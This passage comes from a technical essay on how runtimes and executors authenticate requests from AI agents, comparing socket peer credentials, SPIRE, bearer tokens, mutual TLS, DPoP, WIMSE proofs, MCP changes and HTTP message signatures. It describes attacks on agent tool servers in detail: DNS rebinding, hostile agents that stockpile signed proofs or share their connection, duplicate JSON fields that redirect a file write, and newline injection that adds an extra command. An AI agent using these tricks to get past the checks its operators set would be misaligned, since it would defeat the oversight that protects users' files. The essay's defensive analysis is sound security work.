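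Dileo, who found the flaw, recommended a private socket pair or a socket with a path. Some draft fixes instead kept the abstract socket and tried to improve the check. One added a secret, but Dileo's company, NCC Group, found that timing differences could help an attacker guess it and that the random numbers used to create it were biased. Another inspected the caller through its process number, and NCC Group warned of a possible race. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.3.9 and 1.4.3, but containers already running stayed vulnerable until someone restarted them. Restricting who can reach a socket seems easier to get right than distinguishing good callers from bad ones after they connect.

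### When cryptography adds nothing

If the kernel already identifies the peer, a tag on each request may seem pointless. The argument for leaving it out has four premises:

1. The executor can trust the kernel, and nobody hostile controls it.
2. The executor can distinguish the runtime from every other possible peer.
3. No process relays messages between the runtime and the executor.
4. The runtime has not passed its end of the connection to another process.

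Together they imply that the runtime wrote every byte the executor receives. On a stream socket, the kernel also delivers the bytes unchanged and in order, and no other process can insert an old request. A MAC would then give the executor no new information. A signature could still help an auditor later, but it would not change whether the executor accepts the request as the runtime's.

All four premises hold for a carefully made socket pair. A trusted launcher starts the runtime with one end and the executor with the other, then closes its own copies. The runtime and executor run under separate accounts, and neither lets another process inherit, copy or receive its end. `SO_PEERCRED` can't identify the peer here because it reports the launcher at both ends, so the executor relies on how the launcher set up the connection. Biederman described this arrangement, and OpenSSH's privilege separation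 depends on it.

The first premise fails if an attacker gains control of the kernel. Cryptography doesn't protect the executor then, because the attacker can read keys from memory or change the file without going through the executor. Even if a separate device holds the key, the attacker can ask it for signatures while posing as the runtime.

The second fails when several agents share an account and connect to one socket. In Commey's tests, authentication stopped one agent from impersonating another, clients without a registered key from connecting, and attackers from tampering with requests. But a key distinguishes two agents only if neither can read the other's, which requires some isolation between them. The same isolation could give each agent a private socket instead. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, mentions this option. The software that starts a container can place a particular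 socket inside it, so the server can identify the calling container. *Aegis OS* needs its tokens because it lacks this separation.

The third premise fails when someone installs a bridge. Suppose an operator wants to reach the executor from a container where `/run/executor` isn't visible. The operator runs a small program under the `runtime` account that listens on TCP port 7000 and copies everything it receives to `exec.sock`. For every connection through the port, the kernel reports the bridge's process number and the user `runtime` to the executor. If the agent can reach the port, it can send `vat = 0`, and the kernel will report the same process number and user as for a legitimate request through the bridge. File permissions can't keep the agent out, because a TCP port has none. The kernel can't identify the original caller either. Dumazet notes in *af_unix* that only Unix domain sockets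 fill in the field that stores a peer's process.

The bridge could authenticate its own callers, but the executor would then have to trust the bridge. Otherwise, each request needs proof that the bridge can forward but not create, which a later section covers. A program can also become a relay by accident. In server-side request forgery, an attacker causes a legitimate program to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. To guard against this, SPIFFE requires every request to its local service to carry a fixed header, which the attacker often can't add. The header is public, so it doesn't authenticate the caller.

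The fourth premise fails if the runtime connects and then starts a helper that inherits the connection, because the executor still identifies the runtime as its peer. A process can also deliberately pass a connection to another process in an `SCM_RIGHTS` message, which gives the recipient a working copy. If the runtime keeps a key in its own memory and uses it to add a MAC to each request, the executor can reject anything the helper writes. `SCM_CREDENTIALS` can also reveal the change of process without a key, as long as the helper lacks the privilege to send a false process ID.

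Between the runtime and the executor, a private socket pair can satisfy the argument's premises, so a designer who uses one can reasonably leave out the MAC. On the agent's connection, the fourth premise is hard to guarantee because a hostile agent may deliberately share its end. The connection therefore identifies the sandbox at best, as a key would.

### How SPIRE turns a local identity into a certificate

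A program on another machine cannot verify the kernel's report. SPIRE, software that implements the SPIFFE standard, converts the report into a certificate that other machines can check. It runs a local service on each machine called the SPIRE agent, which is unrelated to AI agents.

Suppose the runtime needs a certificate. It connects to the local service over a Unix domain socket and presents no credential. The SPIFFE standard forbids the service to demand one, because a program that has just started may not have any secret yet. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes what happens next. The service gets the caller's process number from the socket and passes it to plugins, which look up facts such as the user number, the group number and the container. SPIRE calls these facts selectors. An administrator has already registered which selectors each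 identity requires, and the service compares the two sets:

```
issue identity I to process P  if  selectors required for I  ⊆  selectors found for P
```

If they match, the service returns a signed certificate, its private key, and the public keys needed to check other programs' certificates. The runtime can then identify itself over TLS to a program on another machine.

The certificate identifies a program only as precisely as the selectors do. If the runtime's identity requires only user ID 1001, every process under that account can obtain the runtime's certificate. Two agents with the same selectors also get the same identity. To tell agents apart, an administrator must first give them separate accounts or containers.

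Reused process numbers can cause errors here too, because the plugins look up facts by number. SPIRE's *Package peertracker* therefore watches for the caller's exit, and according to its documentation, developers should check after using the number that the caller is still alive.

The runtime can't use a certificate to authenticate the local service, because it may not yet have the public keys needed to verify one. Under SPIFFE, the runtime must instead rely on the service's privileged position on the machine. The runtime finds the socket through its configuration or an environment variable, so anyone who controls these can direct it to a false service. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* gives a default path under `/tmp`, where any user can normally create files. A directory that only the administrator can write to would be safer.

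In Unit 42's tests, an attacker with administrator rights on the machine could change the information that SPIRE uses to recognise containers, so that SPIRE issued one program's identity to another. Unit 42 had not seen anyone use this technique in a real attack. It advises organisations to treat the compromise of a machine as the compromise of every identity available there. The certificates that SPIRE issues expire quickly, which limits how long a stolen one remains useful after the attacker has lost access.

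## Identifying the peer over HTTP

When the agent posts its request for `config/tax.toml` to the runtime on TCP port 7000, the kernel gives the runtime only the caller's network address and port. On a Unix domain socket, the kernel would report the caller's user and process instead.

Many local tools listen only on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which is used for connections within one machine. This stops other computers from connecting directly, but it doesn't identify the caller. Any program or agent on the machine can reach the port from any account, including from a container that shares the host's network, unless it runs in a container with its own network namespace and therefore a separate loopback interface. A proxy or tunnel on the machine can also forward requests from outside, which then appear to come from 127.0.0.1. On Linux, the runtime could use `/proc/net/tcp` to look up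 which user owns the other end of a connection, but this doesn't distinguish between agents running under the same account.

The user's web browser is a local process too, and it runs code from every site the user visits. A script on `attacker.example` can make the browser send a POST request to `http://127.0.0.1:7000`. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which lets a script read responses only from its own origin unless the other server allows it. An origin is the combination of scheme (`http` or `https`), host name and port. The policy hides the runtime's reply from the script, but the runtime may already have written `vat = 0`.

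A browser asks the server for permission before sending some requests to another origin, such as one that declares its body as JSON. A script can avoid this step by declaring the body as plain text. The attack then works if the runtime parses the body as JSON anyway.

### DNS rebinding and the Host and Origin headers

An attacker can use DNS rebinding to bypass the restriction on reading replies. DNS translates host names into addresses, and the owner of a domain controls which addresses its names translate to.

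1. The user opens a page at `http://attacker.example:7000`, which comes from the attacker's server.
2. The attacker changes the DNS answer for `attacker.example` to 127.0.0.1.
3. A script on the page sends another request to `http://attacker.example:7000`. The browser looks up the name again and connects to the runtime.
4. The scheme, name and port are the same as before, so the browser lets the script read the runtime's reply.

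The attacker can now read project files through the runtime as well as overwrite them. The browser doesn't check whether the runtime allows the script's requests, because it treats the runtime as part of the script's own site.

Two request headers can reveal these attacks. `Host` contains the name and port the client was trying to reach, and `Origin` contains the origin of the page that made the request.

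| Sender of a POST request | `Host` | `Origin` |
|---|---|---|
| Script on `attacker.example`, addressing 127.0.0.1 | `127.0.0.1:7000` | `http://attacker.example` |
| Script on `attacker.example:7000`, after DNS rebinding | `attacker.example:7000` | `http://attacker.example:7000` |
| The agent's HTTP library | `127.0.0.1:7000` | Usually absent |
| A hostile local program | Anything it likes | Anything it likes |

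A runtime should check both `Host` and `Origin`. If it accepts only its own names in `Host`, it will reject the rebinding attack but not the simpler one. Checking `Origin` stops both attacks when the request is a POST. But browsers usually omit `Origin` from a GET request to the page's own site, so only the `Host` check stops a rebinding attack that reads files with GET.

Both checks work because a script in an ordinary browser can't set these headers. Any other program on the machine can set them and pass the checks, so the checks don't authenticate the agent.

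The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call tools on servers, requires servers to validate the `Origin` header on all incoming connections and return an error if it is present and invalid (*Streamable HTTP*, revision of 28 July 2026). It does not require them to reject requests without the header. MCP's own Python client didn't send one, and some stricter servers rejected its requests, according to Bartok9 (2026) in *fix(client): send same-origin Origin header from streamable HTTP client*. Bartok9 proposed that the client set an acceptable value itself. This would solve the compatibility problem, but a hostile program could also set an acceptable value.

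MCP's software libraries have applied the `Host` and `Origin` checks unevenly. The Rust library rejected requests that failed either check but logged nothing when it did so, which left operators unable to set up alerts for attempted attacks. *feat(http): log Host/Origin rejections* (DaleSeo, 2026) added a warning. For the Java library, Kehrlann (2026) proposed an `Origin` check that is off by default.

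### Local servers that did not authenticate callers

The MCP specification recommends but does not require that a local server listen only on 127.0.0.1 and that servers authenticate their callers, so a server can comply without identifying them.

MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, has a client and a proxy that can start programs on the developer's machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) records that versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the two, so unauthenticated requests could launch commands. NIST, the US standards institute, lists the flaw under missing authentication. Its severity is rated 9.4 out of 10. The rating is for an attack over the network that requires no privileges and only passive involvement from the user, which would fit a developer opening a malicious web page.

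*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a source-code audit of OpenClaw, analysed 446 advisories published between late January and mid-May about flaws in the project's code. Ten were for missing authentication. The largest class, with 77, was authorization bypass, where the code usually did contain a check somewhere. OpenClaw's developers thus seem to have had more trouble deciding what a caller may do than remembering to check who the caller is. But the advisories cover only one project, and only the flaws that people found and disclosed.

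The audit counted flaws in code but did not measure how many installations were open to attack. Zhang and colleagues cite the cybersecurity company Bitsight for the figure of tens of thousands of instances exposed online and open to remote code execution.

Semgrep and CodeQL, two standard code scanners, detected five and three of the ten missing-authentication flaws, respectively. With extra rules that Zhang and colleagues wrote for agent runtimes, Semgrep detected eight and CodeQL detected all ten. These counts are generous, because any warning in a file that the repair later changed counted as a detection. When Zhang and colleagues ran the new rules on OpenClaw's current code and inspected 50 warnings, only six were correct. A developer can test for this flaw more directly by sending a request without credentials to each of the runtime's endpoints and confirming that every request is rejected.

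### Bearer tokens and server certificates

The simplest way to authenticate the agent is to put a secret in every request:

```
POST /actions HTTP/1.1
Host: runtime.example:7000
Authorization: Bearer 7f3c91d2...
```

This secret is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever presents it. A web page can't guess a long random token, so requiring one in this header stops the browser attacks described above. A token in a cookie is less safe, because the browser may attach it to a request that a hostile page started. The runtime can use tokens to tell agents apart only if each agent has its own.

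Anyone who sees one request can copy its token and use it to send other requests until the token expires or the runtime revokes it. A false server that took port 7000 before the runtime did could do the same. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes malicious servers that collect tokens this way and use them at other servers. Naming the intended server inside each token would prevent this, but Fett, Campbell and colleagues consider it too cumbersome for many deployments. They also list token leaks through faults in other software, including Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used TLS library.

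TLS with a server certificate protects the token in transit and keeps it from a process that merely took the runtime's port. Public certificate authorities don't issue certificates for `localhost`, so the launcher has to tell the agent which certificate or private authority to trust for a local runtime.

TLS also blocks DNS rebinding, because the browser expects a certificate for `attacker.example` and the runtime can't present one. It doesn't block a request that a hostile page sends to the runtime's real name if the browser trusts the runtime's certificate. It also doesn't protect a token that has leaked into a log or crash report, because anyone who finds the token can present it over their own TLS connection.

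### Mutual TLS and certificate-bound tokens

With mutual TLS, the agent also authenticates itself with a certificate, so its requests don't need to contain a reusable secret, and someone who reads a request in a log can't use it to impersonate the agent.

The runtime still has to decide which certificates to accept. RFC 8705, a standard from the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), describes two methods for servers that issue tokens, and a runtime can use either. In the first, the server accepts a certificate from a trusted authority if it contains the name registered for that client. In the second, the server accepts only a certificate that exactly matches one registered in advance for that client, so a client can sign its own. The second method suits a launcher that already enrols each agent's public key with the runtime.

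Sometimes the runtime doesn't know what an agent may do and relies on another server for that. In OAuth, a widely used framework for delegating access, an authorization server issues an access token that represents the client's permissions, and the client presents it to the server that holds the data. These are normally bearer tokens. RFC 8705 ties such a token to a certificate as follows:

1. The agent connects to the authorization server with mutual TLS, which shows that it holds the private key for its certificate.
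2. The authorization server puts a SHA-256 hash of the certificate in the token, in a field called `x5t#S256`.
3. The agent connects to the runtime with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The runtime gets the certificate from its TLS software, computes the hash and refuses the request if it differs from the one in the token.

A thief who has only the token fails at step 4. To use the token, the thief also needs the private key or a way to send requests through the agent's own connection. The runtime doesn't have to check who signed the certificate, because the hash already identifies the right certificate.

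This arrangement has some practical drawbacks. The runtime must ask for a certificate during the handshake, before it has seen any token, so it has to know in advance which callers will need one. Tokens also stop working when the agent's certificate changes, so an agent with short-lived certificates, such as those from SPIRE, would have to obtain new tokens each time.

Mutual TLS protects the request body, as ordinary TLS does. TLS early data, which a client can send before the handshake finishes, needs separate treatment because an attacker may be able to replay it. If a proxy in front of the runtime ends the agent's connection and opens another, the runtime doesn't receive the agent's handshake and must rely on the proxy to identify the caller.

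### DPoP

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF standardised as RFC 9449, puts the proof inside the HTTP request. It works even if the software that handles TLS doesn't support client certificates. The agent creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the access token to the public key. For each request, the agent signs a small JSON object called a JSON Web Token and sends it in a `DPoP` header alongside the access token. For the tax file, its contents could be:

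```
header:   {"typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256", "jwk": <agent's public key>}
payload:  {"jti": "q7Vn2kXw0aLr9TzB",
           "htm": "POST",
           "htu": "https://runtime.example:7000/actions",
           "iat": 1791331200,
           "ath": <SHA-256 hash of the access token>,
           "nonce": <value recently supplied by the runtime>}
```

`typ` marks the object as a DPoP proof, so an attacker can't use something the agent signed for another purpose in its place, and `alg` identifies the signature algorithm. `jti` is a random identifier for this proof. `htm` and `htu` are the request's method and address, without the query string. `iat` is when the proof was created. `nonce` appears only if the runtime has supplied a value.

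The runtime checks the signature with the public key in `jwk`. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign with it, so the runtime must also confirm that the access token is tied to the same key and that the token's hash matches `ath`. Fett and colleagues stress that a valid proof alone isn't enough to decide whether to grant access.

A thief can't use the access token without a proof, but one who captures both can resend them to the same address, with the same method, for as long as the runtime accepts the proof. Fett and colleagues prefer to limit that period to seconds or minutes. A runtime can also store each `jti` and reject any proof that reuses one.

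Remembering identifiers does not protect the request body, because the proof doesn't cover it. A hostile proxy that ends the TLS connection can change `21` to `12` in the agent's request and pass it on with a valid, unused proof. Fett and colleagues left the body and most headers out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, and rely on TLS to protect them, so DPoP always requires HTTPS.

The gap matters more for MCP than for an ordinary web service, where different actions often have different addresses. An MCP client sends every call as a POST to a single address, so `htm` and `htu` are always the same. A hostile proxy could take the proof from a harmless read and attach it to an overwrite. To prevent this, the agent has to sign the content too, for instance with HTTP Message Signatures, another IETF standard.

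A hostile agent can also make proofs in advance, so a valid proof may come from a sender that doesn't have the key. Because the agent chooses the value of `iat`, it can sign proofs dated for next week and send them to an accomplice along with the access token. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and later uses them outside the bank's audit controls.

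The `nonce` field prevents this stockpiling. The runtime refuses a request that lacks a current nonce and supplies an unpredictable value in the `DPoP-Nonce` header. The agent then signs a new proof that includes that value. This adds an exchange, although the runtime can avoid later ones by supplying the next nonce in a successful reply. The runtime may accept the same nonce several times, as long as it still checks that each `jti` is new. Without nonces, stockpiled proofs work only until the access token expires, because `ath` ties each proof to that token. Fett and colleagues therefore recommend short-lived tokens where servers don't use nonces.

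A nonce doesn't stop an accomplice who can communicate with the agent in real time, because the agent can obtain any signature the accomplice asks for, even if a separate process holds the key. An attacker inside the client may also be able to obtain a new token tied to the attacker's own key, and would then no longer need the agent. An authorization server could block this by issuing tokens only for keys that the launcher enrolled.

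### The Workload Proof Token

DPoP can tie a token to a key without identifying the program that holds the key. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) working group is developing a similar proof that also identifies the program, or "workload". *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (IETF, 2026) defines the Workload Identity Token, which ties a program's public key to its identity. The program must send this token with a Workload Proof Token, which it signs with the matching private key. The latest draft of the proof, *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026), is dated 27 August and may still change.

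| What the signature covers | DPoP proof | Workload Proof Token |
|---|---|---|
| The credential it accompanies | `ath`, a hash of the access token | `wth`, a hash of the identity token |
| Address | `htu` | `aud` |
| HTTP method | `htm` | Not covered |
| Time | `iat`, when the client made it | `exp`, when it expires |
| Unique identifier | `jti` | `jti` |
| Value chosen by the server | `nonce`, if supplied | None defined |
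| Tokens about the user or the task | Not covered | `tth` and `oth`, which are hashes of them |
| Body and most headers | Not covered | Not covered |

A thief who steals the identity token can't use it without the private key. A thief who also captures a proof can send it with a different body or method, such as DELETE instead of GET, until the proof expires. The draft recommends, but doesn't require, that the server remember each `jti`. Campbell and Schwenkschuster state that the proof doesn't protect against an actively malicious program between the two ends. They also forbid software to log raw proofs by default, because an attacker who reads the log might be able to reuse them.

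The draft appears weaker than DPoP against a hostile agent that makes proofs in advance. A server should reject a proof whose expiry time is unreasonably far in the future, but an agent could sign one proof for each minute of the coming day, and each would look normal when used at its intended time. Without a nonce from the server, the agent can keep using these proofs until the identity token expires. Operators of a closed system may add their own fields, so they could add a nonce.

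When a server checks the address in a proof, Campbell and Schwenkschuster require it to take its permitted names from a trusted source, such as its own configuration, and never from the request. Suppose the agent sends a valid proof to a malicious server at `https://a.example/actions`. That server forwards the proof to `b.example` but writes `a.example` in the `Host` header. If `b.example` works out its own address from `Host`, the address in the proof seems correct and `b.example` accepts it.

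The August draft also moved the proof into the `Authorization` header. The March version, IETF's *WIMSE Workload-Proof-Token* (2026), still had a field for the hash of an OAuth access token. A request can have only one `Authorization` header, so it can no longer contain both a Workload Proof Token and an ordinary bearer token there, as Campbell and Schwenkschuster intended. If a server accepted either credential as proof of the caller's identity, an attacker would need only the weaker one. A server that expects an OAuth token in that header would have to change to accept these proofs.

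### MCP requests without sessions

Before the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client began with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier for the client to repeat in later requests. An example from the Agentic AI Foundation shows the identifier in an `Mcp-Session-Id` header, which tied the client to the server instance that issued it. According to the protocol's changelog, the revision removed both the handshake and the sessions. Every request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any instance of the server can answer it.

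A server that used to authenticate the agent once and then trust the session identifier must now authenticate every request. This is probably an improvement, since an identifier used that way was a bearer token. With mutual TLS, the handshake can authenticate every request on the connection, as long as the connection ends at the server. Otherwise each request needs its own credential or proof. The revision also recommends that clients include their name and version in each request, but these don't authenticate the client.

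Removing sessions makes it harder to detect replayed proofs. Model Context Protocol (2026) presents the change as a way to run a server behind a simple load balancer, without a shared session store. But if each instance records only the proofs it has received, an attacker can replay a captured proof to a different instance. Fett and colleagues say that enforcing single use may not be feasible on servers without shared state.

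An MCP client can still open a stream for notifications about changes, which may stay open for a long time. A server that checks credentials only when the stream opens will keep sending notifications after someone revokes the agent's access, unless it closes the stream.

A server may also need answers from the user before it can act. It then returns a list of questions, and the client resends the original request with the answers. The server has to authenticate this second request too, and it shouldn't treat answers that came through the agent as evidence of the user's consent.

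Servers that need to keep state between calls now give the client a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. The model may therefore see the handle and reveal it, for example in a message or a file. If the handle alone granted access, anyone who found it could continue the agent's work. The server should record which authenticated caller received each handle and reject it from any other caller.

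## Making sure the request acted on is the request sent

A DPoP proof or a Workload Proof Token shows who holds a key, but it doesn't cover the request body, so it can't show that the agent wrote `vat = 21`. A valid authentication tag shows only that the bytes it covers are unchanged. Before relying on the contents, the runtime also needs to know that the tag covers every field that affects the outcome, and that the sender and the runtime interpret the bytes the same way. Otherwise, an attacker could change a field outside the tag or exploit the difference in interpretation.

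### Signing parts of an HTTP request

The agent can't simply sign the raw bytes of an HTTP request, because proxies may legitimately change them by reordering headers, merging two headers of the same name or converting the request from HTTP/1.1 to HTTP/2. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) therefore defines a signature over selected parts of a message. The signer and the verifier each build a short text, the signature base, from their own copy of the message, so the signature base is never sent over the network.

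Suppose the user wants to see the tax correction before anyone makes it. The agent adds `dry_run=true` to the address, which tells the runtime to check the request and describe the change without writing the file:

```
POST /actions?dry_run=true HTTP/1.1
Host: runtime.example:7000
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Digest: sha-256=:<SHA-256 hash of the body>:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1791331200;nonce="q7Vn2kXw0aLr";keyid="agent-7"
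Signature: sig1=:<signature>:

{"action": "overwrite", "path": "config/tax.toml", "content": "vat = 21"}
```

The agent made the signature over this base:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": runtime.example:7000
"@path": /actions
"content-digest": sha-256=:<SHA-256 hash of the body>:
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "content-digest");created=1791331200;nonce="q7Vn2kXw0aLr";keyid="agent-7"
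```

Each line consists of a name in quotation marks, a colon, a space and a value. Names that begin with `@` refer to parts of the message that aren't ordinary headers. `@method` is the HTTP method, and `@authority` and `@path` together give the target. `@authority` is the host in lower case, followed by the port unless it is the default. Backman and colleagues prefer `@authority` to the `Host` header, which exists only in HTTP/1.1.

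The last line lists the covered parts, in order, followed by the time of signing, the nonce and the name of the key. Because the signature covers this list, a proxy can't remove an entry and then change that part of the request. The runtime copies the list from `Signature-Input`, rebuilds the base from the request it received, and checks the signature with the public key it has on record for `agent-7`.

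The signature base includes the body's hash, carried in the `Content-Digest` header, but not the body itself. Backman and colleagues warn that the runtime must also hash the body it received and compare the result with that header. Otherwise, an attacker can change `21` to `12` in the body, leave the header unchanged and still pass the signature check.

Now a hostile proxy deletes `?dry_run=true` from the address. The method, host, path and body are unchanged, so the runtime builds the same signature base and the signature verifies. The runtime then overwrites the file instead of describing the change. The standard's main worked example has the same gap, because it covers the path `/foo` but not the query `?param=Value&Pet=dog`. That is harmless only if the query doesn't affect what the server does.

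The agent could close the gap by also signing `@query`, or by signing `@target-uri`, the complete address. But the agent chooses what to sign, so the runtime needs its own list of required parts and must reject a signature that omits any of them. A signature that covered no parts would be valid on any message. Backman and colleagues advise verifiers to require as much coverage as the application allows and to trust only the signed parts. They also recommend testing with invalid signatures, because a server that has stopped checking signatures will still accept valid ones.

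### The WIMSE profile and its proxies

*WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) makes these choices for programs that identify themselves with a Workload Identity Token. In the latest draft, from October, the sender must sign the method, path and query. If the address has no query, the sender signs a lone `?`, so nobody can add a query later without invalidating the signature. Each message body must have a `Content-Digest`, which the recipient must check against the content. The proxy in the example would therefore fail if it changed either the query or the body.

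The sender must also sign certain headers if they are present. Salowey and Sheffer's August draft listed these as `Content-Type`, `Content-Digest`, `Authorization`, the identity token and a token that describes the transaction. The signature must include a creation time, an expiry time a few minutes later and a nonce. It must not specify a key or an algorithm, because the identity token already contains both and a second copy of either could contradict it.

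This list excludes the host and port because proxies and load balancers that end the TLS connection commonly rewrite them, which would invalidate a signature over them. Instead, the sender names the intended recipient in a signed parameter called `wimse-aud`. The recipient compares this value, character by character, with the names in its own configuration. Even an extra slash at the end causes a rejection, so operators have to list every form they want to accept.

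A proxy that terminates the TLS connection can read the request, the identity token and the signature. It can't change anything the signature covers without invalidating it, but it can change any other header, or record the request and send it again. Salowey and Sheffer think the profile removes most of the risk from an actively hostile proxy. This seems fair for a runtime that takes its instructions only from the method, address and body. It doesn't seem fair for one that chooses a project from a custom header, unless the sender signs that header too.

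An honest proxy may need to change something that the signature covers. Backman and colleagues describe a proxy that verifies the client's signature, changes the request and adds its own signature to the new version. The recipient can then verify what the proxy sent, but must trust the proxy about what the client sent. Salowey and Sheffer leave such re-signing to each deployment, because it would authenticate the proxy instead of the original sender. They allow a proxy to add an unrelated signature. The recipient identifies the WIMSE signature by a signed tag rather than a label such as `sig1`, which a proxy can rename. If two signatures have the WIMSE tag, the recipient must reject the message.

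The profile protects more of the message than the Workload Proof Token does, and it can also protect replies. But it works only over HTTP, and developers have to implement a second signature format in addition to the identity token's. The draft states its security goals semiformally to support future formal verification.

### Exact bytes or a canonical form

Both ends convert the headers to an agreed form, so harmless rewriting doesn't break the signature. `Content-Digest` is a hash of the body's exact bytes, so a proxy breaks the signature even if it only compresses the body.

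A designer who tags JSON messages has the same choice. The sender can turn the request into a string once, tag that string and send it unchanged, as OpenClaw does. JSON Web Signature, the format behind DPoP proofs, also protects a fixed string, after encoding it in characters that other software is unlikely to alter. The receiver checks the tag against the bytes it received before parsing them.

The alternative is a canonical form, a single agreed encoding for each message. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, which is also known as RFC 8785, define one for JSON. The procedure removes spaces between elements, writes strings and numbers as JavaScript would, sorts the fields of every object by name and encodes the result as UTF-8. Arrays keep their order. The tax request becomes:

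```
{"action":"overwrite","content":"vat = 21","path":"config/tax.toml"}
```

A program can now store the request in a database, reorder its fields and print it with indentation, and the tag will still verify. Rundgren and colleagues see this as the main advantage, because the signed request remains an ordinary JSON object that people can read and log.

Signing a canonical form requires the receiver to parse the request and check its structure before verifying the signature, so an attacker without a key can send input to the parser and the canonicalising code. If the signature covers the exact bytes sent, the receiver can reject such input before parsing it. Canonicalisation also requires the sender and receiver to implement the canonical form identically. Rundgren and colleagues recall that developers struggled to get XML signatures to validate, usually because of different interpretations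 of intricate rules, and argue that JSON is simple enough to avoid this.

A Unix domain socket doesn't reformat messages, so authenticating the exact bytes is probably the better choice there. A canonical form is more useful when intermediate programs store requests as objects and rebuild the text later. RFC 8785 is informational, not an internet standard, so a designer who uses it should test that the libraries at both ends produce the same output.

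### One message, two readings

Tagging the exact bytes doesn't ensure that two programs interpret them in the same way. A hostile agent could send this request, which names two paths:

```
{"action": "overwrite", "path": "config/tax.toml", "path": "deploy/keys.toml", "content": "vat = 21"}
```

Some JSON parsers keep the first value of a repeated field, and others keep the last. A request could therefore give the path twice, first as a file under `config/` and then as `deploy/keys.toml`. If the runtime's parser keeps the first value, the runtime permits the write and forwards the original text. If the executor's parser keeps the last, the executor overwrites `deploy/keys.toml`. The tag still verifies because it covers the whole message, which nobody has altered.

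If canonicalization accepts duplicate fields, a relay that has no key can change which file a request writes to. Suppose the agent signs a request to write to `config/tax.toml`, and the relay inserts `"path": "deploy/keys.toml"` before the genuine path. The signature library keeps the last value, so it computes the canonical form that the agent signed and accepts the signature. If the code that carries out the request uses a parser that keeps the first value, it writes to the relay's path. A tag over the exact bytes would have exposed the insertion.

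RFC 8785 forbids repeated names in a JSON object, but a program has to check for them while it parses the text, because an ordinary parser discards one of the values before it returns the object. The standard's sample code starts from an object that has already been parsed, so it can't detect the repetition. *vr-jcs*, a Rust implementation, has a separate function for untrusted JSON that rejects duplicates as it parses.

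The runtime can also write a new message for the executor instead of forwarding the agent's text. It parses the request once, applies its policy to the resulting object and generates the message from that same object, so the executor receives only the path that the runtime checked. Any signature the agent made over its original bytes won't match the new message, which matters if the executor is supposed to verify that signature itself.

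Parsers can also disagree about numbers. JavaScript and many other systems store every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which can't represent all integers above 2^53. In a request to delete account 9007199254740993 (2^53 + 1), a parser that uses floating-point values reads the account number as 9007199254740992, which is a different account. The policy check may cover one account while the executor deletes the other.

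RFC 8785 uses floating-point values too, so a lenient implementation gives both account numbers the same canonical form, and a signature for one is also valid for the other. The RFC requires numbers to fit the floating-point format and recommends writing larger or more precise ones as strings. An account identifier is safer as a string anyway, because nobody needs to do arithmetic with it. For smaller numbers, the canonical form removes differences that don't matter, so `21`, `21.0` and `2.1e1` all become `21`.

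A related problem is that Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as "e" followed by an accent, and RFC 8785 deliberately keeps whichever form the sender used. The two spellings of a path have different tags, but some file systems, including the usual one on macOS, treat them as the same name. A policy that refuses one spelling of a protected file's path may therefore allow the other. Even if the runtime and the executor agree on every character of a path, it may lead to a different file by the time the executor opens it.

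### Where a field or a message ends

A designer may decide to skip JSON and compute the tag over the fields joined together. If nothing separates them, the tax request's path and content form this string:

```
config/tax.tomlvat = 21
```

If a tag is computed over the path and content joined without a separator, the path `config/tax.toml` with the content `vat = 21` produces the same string as the path `config/tax.tom` with the content `lvat = 21`. A relay can therefore move the boundary without changing the tag, and the executor will create a useless file and leave the old tax rate in place. A separator helps only if it can't occur inside a field. OpenClaw's tag puts colons between its parts, which is safe as long as the nonce and the timestamp never contain one. The base of an HTTP signature separates its parts with line breaks, which the standard forbids in values.

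HTTP signatures have an ambiguity of this kind in headers that occur more than once, because the signer joins the values with commas. Backman and colleagues give an example with two headers:

```
Example-Header: value, with, lots
Example-Header: of, commas
```

A single header containing `value, with, lots, of, commas` produces the same line in the signature base as two headers of the same name that split the list between them, although an application may treat the two versions differently. For such headers, the signer can add the `bs` parameter, which encodes each header's value separately before joining them.

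A more general remedy is to write the length of each field, in bytes, before the field itself:

```
enc(x) = length of x, ":", x

enc("config/tax.toml") enc("vat = 21")  =  15:config/tax.toml8:vat = 21
enc("config/tax.tom") enc("lvat = 21")  =  14:config/tax.tom9:lvat = 21
```

A parser reads the digits up to the first colon, then that many bytes, and repeats this for each field. There is only one way to divide the string, so different lists of fields can't have the same encoding. The designer should also fix the order of the fields and begin with one that names the type of message. Otherwise, a program could accept a tagged "move" request, with its two paths, as an "overwrite" request with a path and some content.

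The same question arises for whole messages. An ordinary stream socket delivers bytes in order but doesn't record where one message ends and the next begins. Suppose the runtime sends the executor one command per line and inserts the agent's content without checking it. The agent submits content that consists of `vat = 21`, a line break and a second command:

```
overwrite config/tax.toml vat = 21
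delete config/prices.toml
```

If line breaks separate messages and the runtime sends a string containing an unescaped line break, the executor can read two commands, the second of which never passed the runtime's policy. Peer credentials don't help, because the runtime did send both lines. A proper JSON library prevents this by writing a line break inside a string as `\n`. Putting a length before each message also prevents it, whatever the message contains, although the executor should refuse excessively large lengths before it reserves memory for them. Linux also has a type of Unix socket that preserves message boundaries.

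On the HTTP hop, a proxy and the runtime may parse the end of a request differently, for example when the request specifies its length in two conflicting ways. The runtime may then treat the end of one agent's request body as the start of a new request from the proxy, an attack called request smuggling. A runtime that trusts everything on the proxy's connection will carry out the hidden request, but if each request must have a valid signature, the attacker also has to supply one for the hidden request.

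### MCP headers copied from the body

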